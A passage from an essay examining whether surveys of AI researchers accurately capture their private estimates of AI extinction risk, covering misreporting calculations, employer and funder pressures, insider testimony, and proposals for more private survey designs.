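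Much larger errors would require far more misreporting. The 95th percentile of the answers is 70%, so the true median could be above 70% only if more than 45% of respondents understated their estimates. In the other direction, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so the true median for that question is at least 5% unless more than 7.8% of all respondents overstated their estimates.

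AI Impacts made a similar calculation for people who drop out. If the least concerned 5% of people had left early, the true median would be at what now looks like the 47.5th percentile, where the answer is still 5%. Misreporting shifts the median's position about twice as far as dropping out does. Suppose a survey counts 100 people's answers. If five unconcerned people left before being counted, the middle of the full group is about two and a half places lower than it appears. If five unconcerned people are among the 100 and gave high answers, the true middle is five places lower, because each of them is missing from the low end and also takes up a place at the high end.

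The mean is harder to protect from misreporting because one person's answer can change it a lot. If 5% of respondents privately believed 50% but wrote 1%, correcting their answers would raise the mean from 16.2% to about 18.7%. Percentiles can't be used to limit this error without an assumption about how far people's answers differ from their beliefs.

The finding that many researchers are worried is much more reliable than any particular median. If fewer than a quarter of respondents privately believed that the risk is 10% or more, at least 22% of all respondents must have overstated it. It is hard to see why so many people would exaggerate in a confidential survey.

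### Pressure to sound calm

Employees of AI companies have financial reasons to be careful about what they say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from these terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI's dangers. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

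This is good evidence that some staff were afraid to criticise an employer in public. It is weaker evidence that people give false answers in surveys, because fear gives them a reason to do so only if they expect their answers to leak. Staff who are that afraid might also ignore the invitation, which would help explain why so few industry researchers responded.

Ridicule could affect academics too. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Eleven percent said "almost entirely" and 44% said "to a large extent". These respondents may have been thinking of the general public, but a researcher who shares those concerns has some reason to expect colleagues to think less of them. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, more people named hype (5%) than existential risk as their biggest worry.

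AI researchers seem to behave differently when colleagues can identify them. In 2022 Charvi Rastogi and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in which reviewers discussed submitted papers either anonymously or under their names. When names were visible, the final decisions were closer to the scores that senior reviewers had given. Reviewers said that feeling safe to express an opinion should matter most in setting the anonymity policy.

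Some junior reviewers may have deferred out of fear, while others may have sincerely changed their minds after learning that the person who disagreed with them was an expert. The trial also concerned the quality of papers, a less charged subject than whether one's employer might cause a catastrophe. It is still the closest thing to a privacy experiment on AI researchers, and it suggests that being identifiable has a real but modest effect.

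### Pressure to sound worried

People may also feel pressure to overstate the risk. Half of the summit attendees who shared their answers put it at 25% or more. Someone in that community who privately thinks it is 2% might worry that colleagues will think they are naive or question why they are in the job. Much of the money for AI safety work comes from a few funders, who are unlikely to be impressed by an applicant who thinks the danger is negligible.

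Two such funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the Expert Survey. AI Impacts replies that the survey's organisers had little incentive to please them because money for this kind of work was easy to find. That addresses a concern about the people who wrote the questions, but it doesn't rule out that some respondents recognised the organisers and gave the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

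In 2022 AI Impacts sent survey invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. Response rates were similar, which AI Impacts took as a sign that the logos didn't affect who took part. It could also use its data to compare the risk estimates people gave under each logo. If people who saw the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's logo gave noticeably higher estimates, that would be a reason to suspect that they were trying to please. The comparison would be rough, because the organisers adjusted the invitations as they went along instead of assigning them strictly at random.

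An employer's public position can make it safer for employees to express concern about AI risk than to express doubt. CBS News reported that an Anthropic researcher gave an estimate of more than 10%, which was within the range that the company's chief executive had given. An employee there who privately thinks the risk is 0.1% may have more reason to hide that view. An estimate above 10% could be embarrassing at a company whose managers dismiss the subject.

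### Misjudging colleagues

Researchers can only adjust to what they think their colleagues believe, and they are often wrong about it. The NLP Community Metasurvey asked people for their own views and to predict what others would say. Respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that making models bigger would solve practically any important problem. They underestimated support for ideas from linguistics.

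The survey dates from before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of opinion today. It does show that researchers can misjudge what their colleagues believe, even on a subject they discuss constantly. This doesn't prove that anyone was lying, because a few enthusiastic companies and prolific posters could make a belief look common even if everyone spoke sincerely.

Kauk put the Expert Survey's general question to 241 language models, and the median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing what people have written, including published surveys, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. A researcher who asks a chatbot what is reasonable to believe could conclude that both 1% and 50% are eccentric. If the surveys understate concern, models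 trained on them may pass that error on to the next round of respondents.

### What insiders say about private fears

Some insiders say that people in the field are much more worried about AI than they admit in public. In 2025 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged people who worry about AI to say so plainly, arguing that many soften their message in public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Common Dreams reported Coxon as saying that many colleagues in the industry privately fear that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed it was safe to release their companies' strongest internal models.

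Coxon gave up a job to say this, which is good evidence that Coxon meant it but weaker evidence of what the colleagues believe. People tend to confide in those who share their fears, so someone worried enough to resign has probably heard more such confessions than a typical employee. Soares has campaigned for years to stop the development of superintelligence and would benefit if others turned out to secretly agree.

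Anonymity frees sources from pressure by their employer, but they still choose whether to talk, and journalists choose whom to quote. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and each one who secretly fears a catastrophe has a 3% chance of telling a reporter. If 5% of the staff have this fear, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those 100 people will talk. If 50% have it, somebody is practically certain to talk. A story based on one or two sources is therefore almost as likely when 5% of the staff have this fear as when 50% do.

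A report with more independent sources would be more informative, especially if the reporter also said how many people they had asked. "Nine of the 12 people on the team told us this" is much better evidence than "many employees believe". Ideally, the reporter would approach everyone on a team, including people with no known interest in AI safety.

The testimony may not conflict with the surveys. Someone can fear that AI could kill everyone by 2030 while putting the chance at 5%, the median answer in the Expert Survey. Most people would be frightened of an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing. Someone can also think a particular model is unsafe to release without thinking extinction is likely. To show that people were hiding their estimates, the insiders would have to report that colleagues answered the same question with one number in private and a lower one elsewhere.

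People may adjust what they say to suit the listener in private conversations too. For example, an employee may sound more worried than they are when talking to a friend who is about to resign in protest.

By the autumn of 2026, many insiders were speaking openly, and more than a thousand employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such public statements make it less plausible that everyone in the field is too afraid to speak. They don't show whether less famous employees feel equally free to do so, since a well-known researcher can find another job within days.

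The testimony shows that some people in AI companies hold more pessimistic views than they express at work, but not how many. Claiming that most of them do would require a survey.

### Surveying people who are easy to identify

In a survey of one company's research staff, almost everyone is recognisable from a few personal details. Suppose 250 people work there, and each reports their gender (two options), type of job (five), seniority (four) and time at the company (three). That makes 120 possible combinations, or about two people for each. A manager who saw the supposedly anonymous data could identify many of them. Organisers should leave out any personal question they don't need, and publish results only for groups of ten or more.

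Written comments can also identify respondents. Bensinger published his respondents' answers without their names, but in a group of 44 people who read each other's work, a colleague might recognise a favourite argument or turn of phrase. Organisers can paraphrase comments or ask respondents to approve them before publication.

Organisers should also avoid making publication depend on individual consent. The 59 summit attendees who agreed to share their answers may have been more comfortable with their estimates than those who refused. If 20 others had answered but refused to share, and all had given less than 25%, the median for the full group would be lower than the published one. Organisers could instead tell everyone at the start that the overall figures will include all answers, and ask for consent only before releasing individual ones.

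Reminders and payments helped the Expert Survey get more replies, and names are useful for sending both. Two separate organisations, neither of which should be an AI company, could handle the names and the answers. One would know who had responded but never see an answer, and the other would see the answers without knowing whose they were.

When surveying a small company, it is worth trying to reach everyone, because missing responses can create more uncertainty than misreporting. Suppose 200 of the 250 staff reply and 60 of them (30%) put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. The 50 missing people could all agree or all disagree, so the share for the whole company is between 24% and 44%. If up to 5% of respondents also misreported in either direction, the range widens to between 20% and 48%. With 240 replies and the same rates of high estimates and misreporting, the range would be 24% to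 about 38%.

The strongest test of candour is still to give a randomly chosen half of respondents extra privacy. A single laboratory has too few staff to detect anything but a large effect, so staff from several companies would have to take the same survey. The survey should also include a control question that nobody has much reason to lie about. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* includes a suitable one, which asked whether only a few actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. The experts split almost evenly, with 46% saying yes. If extra privacy raised estimates of extinction risk but left answers to this question unchanged, fear would probably explain the lower estimates given without it.

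Both halves need exactly the same wording, because even a small accidental difference could hide any effect of privacy. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included examples of unlikely events.

#### Asking about colleagues and following people who leave

Respondents should also predict their colleagues' answers. The Expert Survey already asks some respondents how much they disagree with a typical AI researcher about when machines will outperform people at every task, and 56% of them say they disagree at least moderately. A similar question about extinction, with a numerical answer, would show whether researchers think they are more worried than their peers.

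Another way to study pressure from employers is to ask people the same question before and after they change jobs, as part of a panel like the one the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Comparing people who leave a company with those who stay would be misleading, because worry about AI may be the reason they left. If estimates jumped as soon as people left for a university, but stayed flat among those who moved to a similar company, the old employer had probably been causing people to understate the risk. The organisers would need a way to link each person's answers without names, such as a code that only the respondent knows.

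#### Interviews and anonymous forms

Interviews let researchers find out what a person means. Someone who says there is a 20% chance that AI will "go badly" might be thinking of extinction, mass unemployment or a dictatorship, and an interviewer can ask which. The interviewer can also ask for reasons and notice when an answer is only a guess. Grace and colleagues used interviews to test new questions before putting them in the survey.

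Interviewees can see whether the interviewer looks surprised, and they know that a distinctive quotation could identify them even without a name attached. Some will therefore play down their fears. Others will tell an interviewer they trust things they would not write on a stranger's survey form. Interviewees could therefore express either more or less concern than survey respondents, and the difference may depend on who conducts the interviews. A well-known AI safety researcher and a sociologist with no position on AI might hear different things from the same person.

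Small interview studies can't measure this difference by comparing two groups. With 20 people who state their view aloud and 20 who write it privately, the share expressing serious concern would have to differ by about 44 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Interviewers could instead have a separate organisation collect a private written estimate from each person, then ask for a number during the conversation. People who remember their first number may repeat it to be consistent, so a small gap wouldn't prove that they were candid. A large gap would be strong evidence that they weren't, provided that the conversation hadn't given them new reasons to change their minds.

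Interviews may be more useful for finding out what researchers are afraid of. If most researchers mention their manager, a survey should keep their answers from the company. If they mention other researchers or journalists, that won't reassure them, and it may be better to collect broad ranges instead of exact figures that could end up in a headline.
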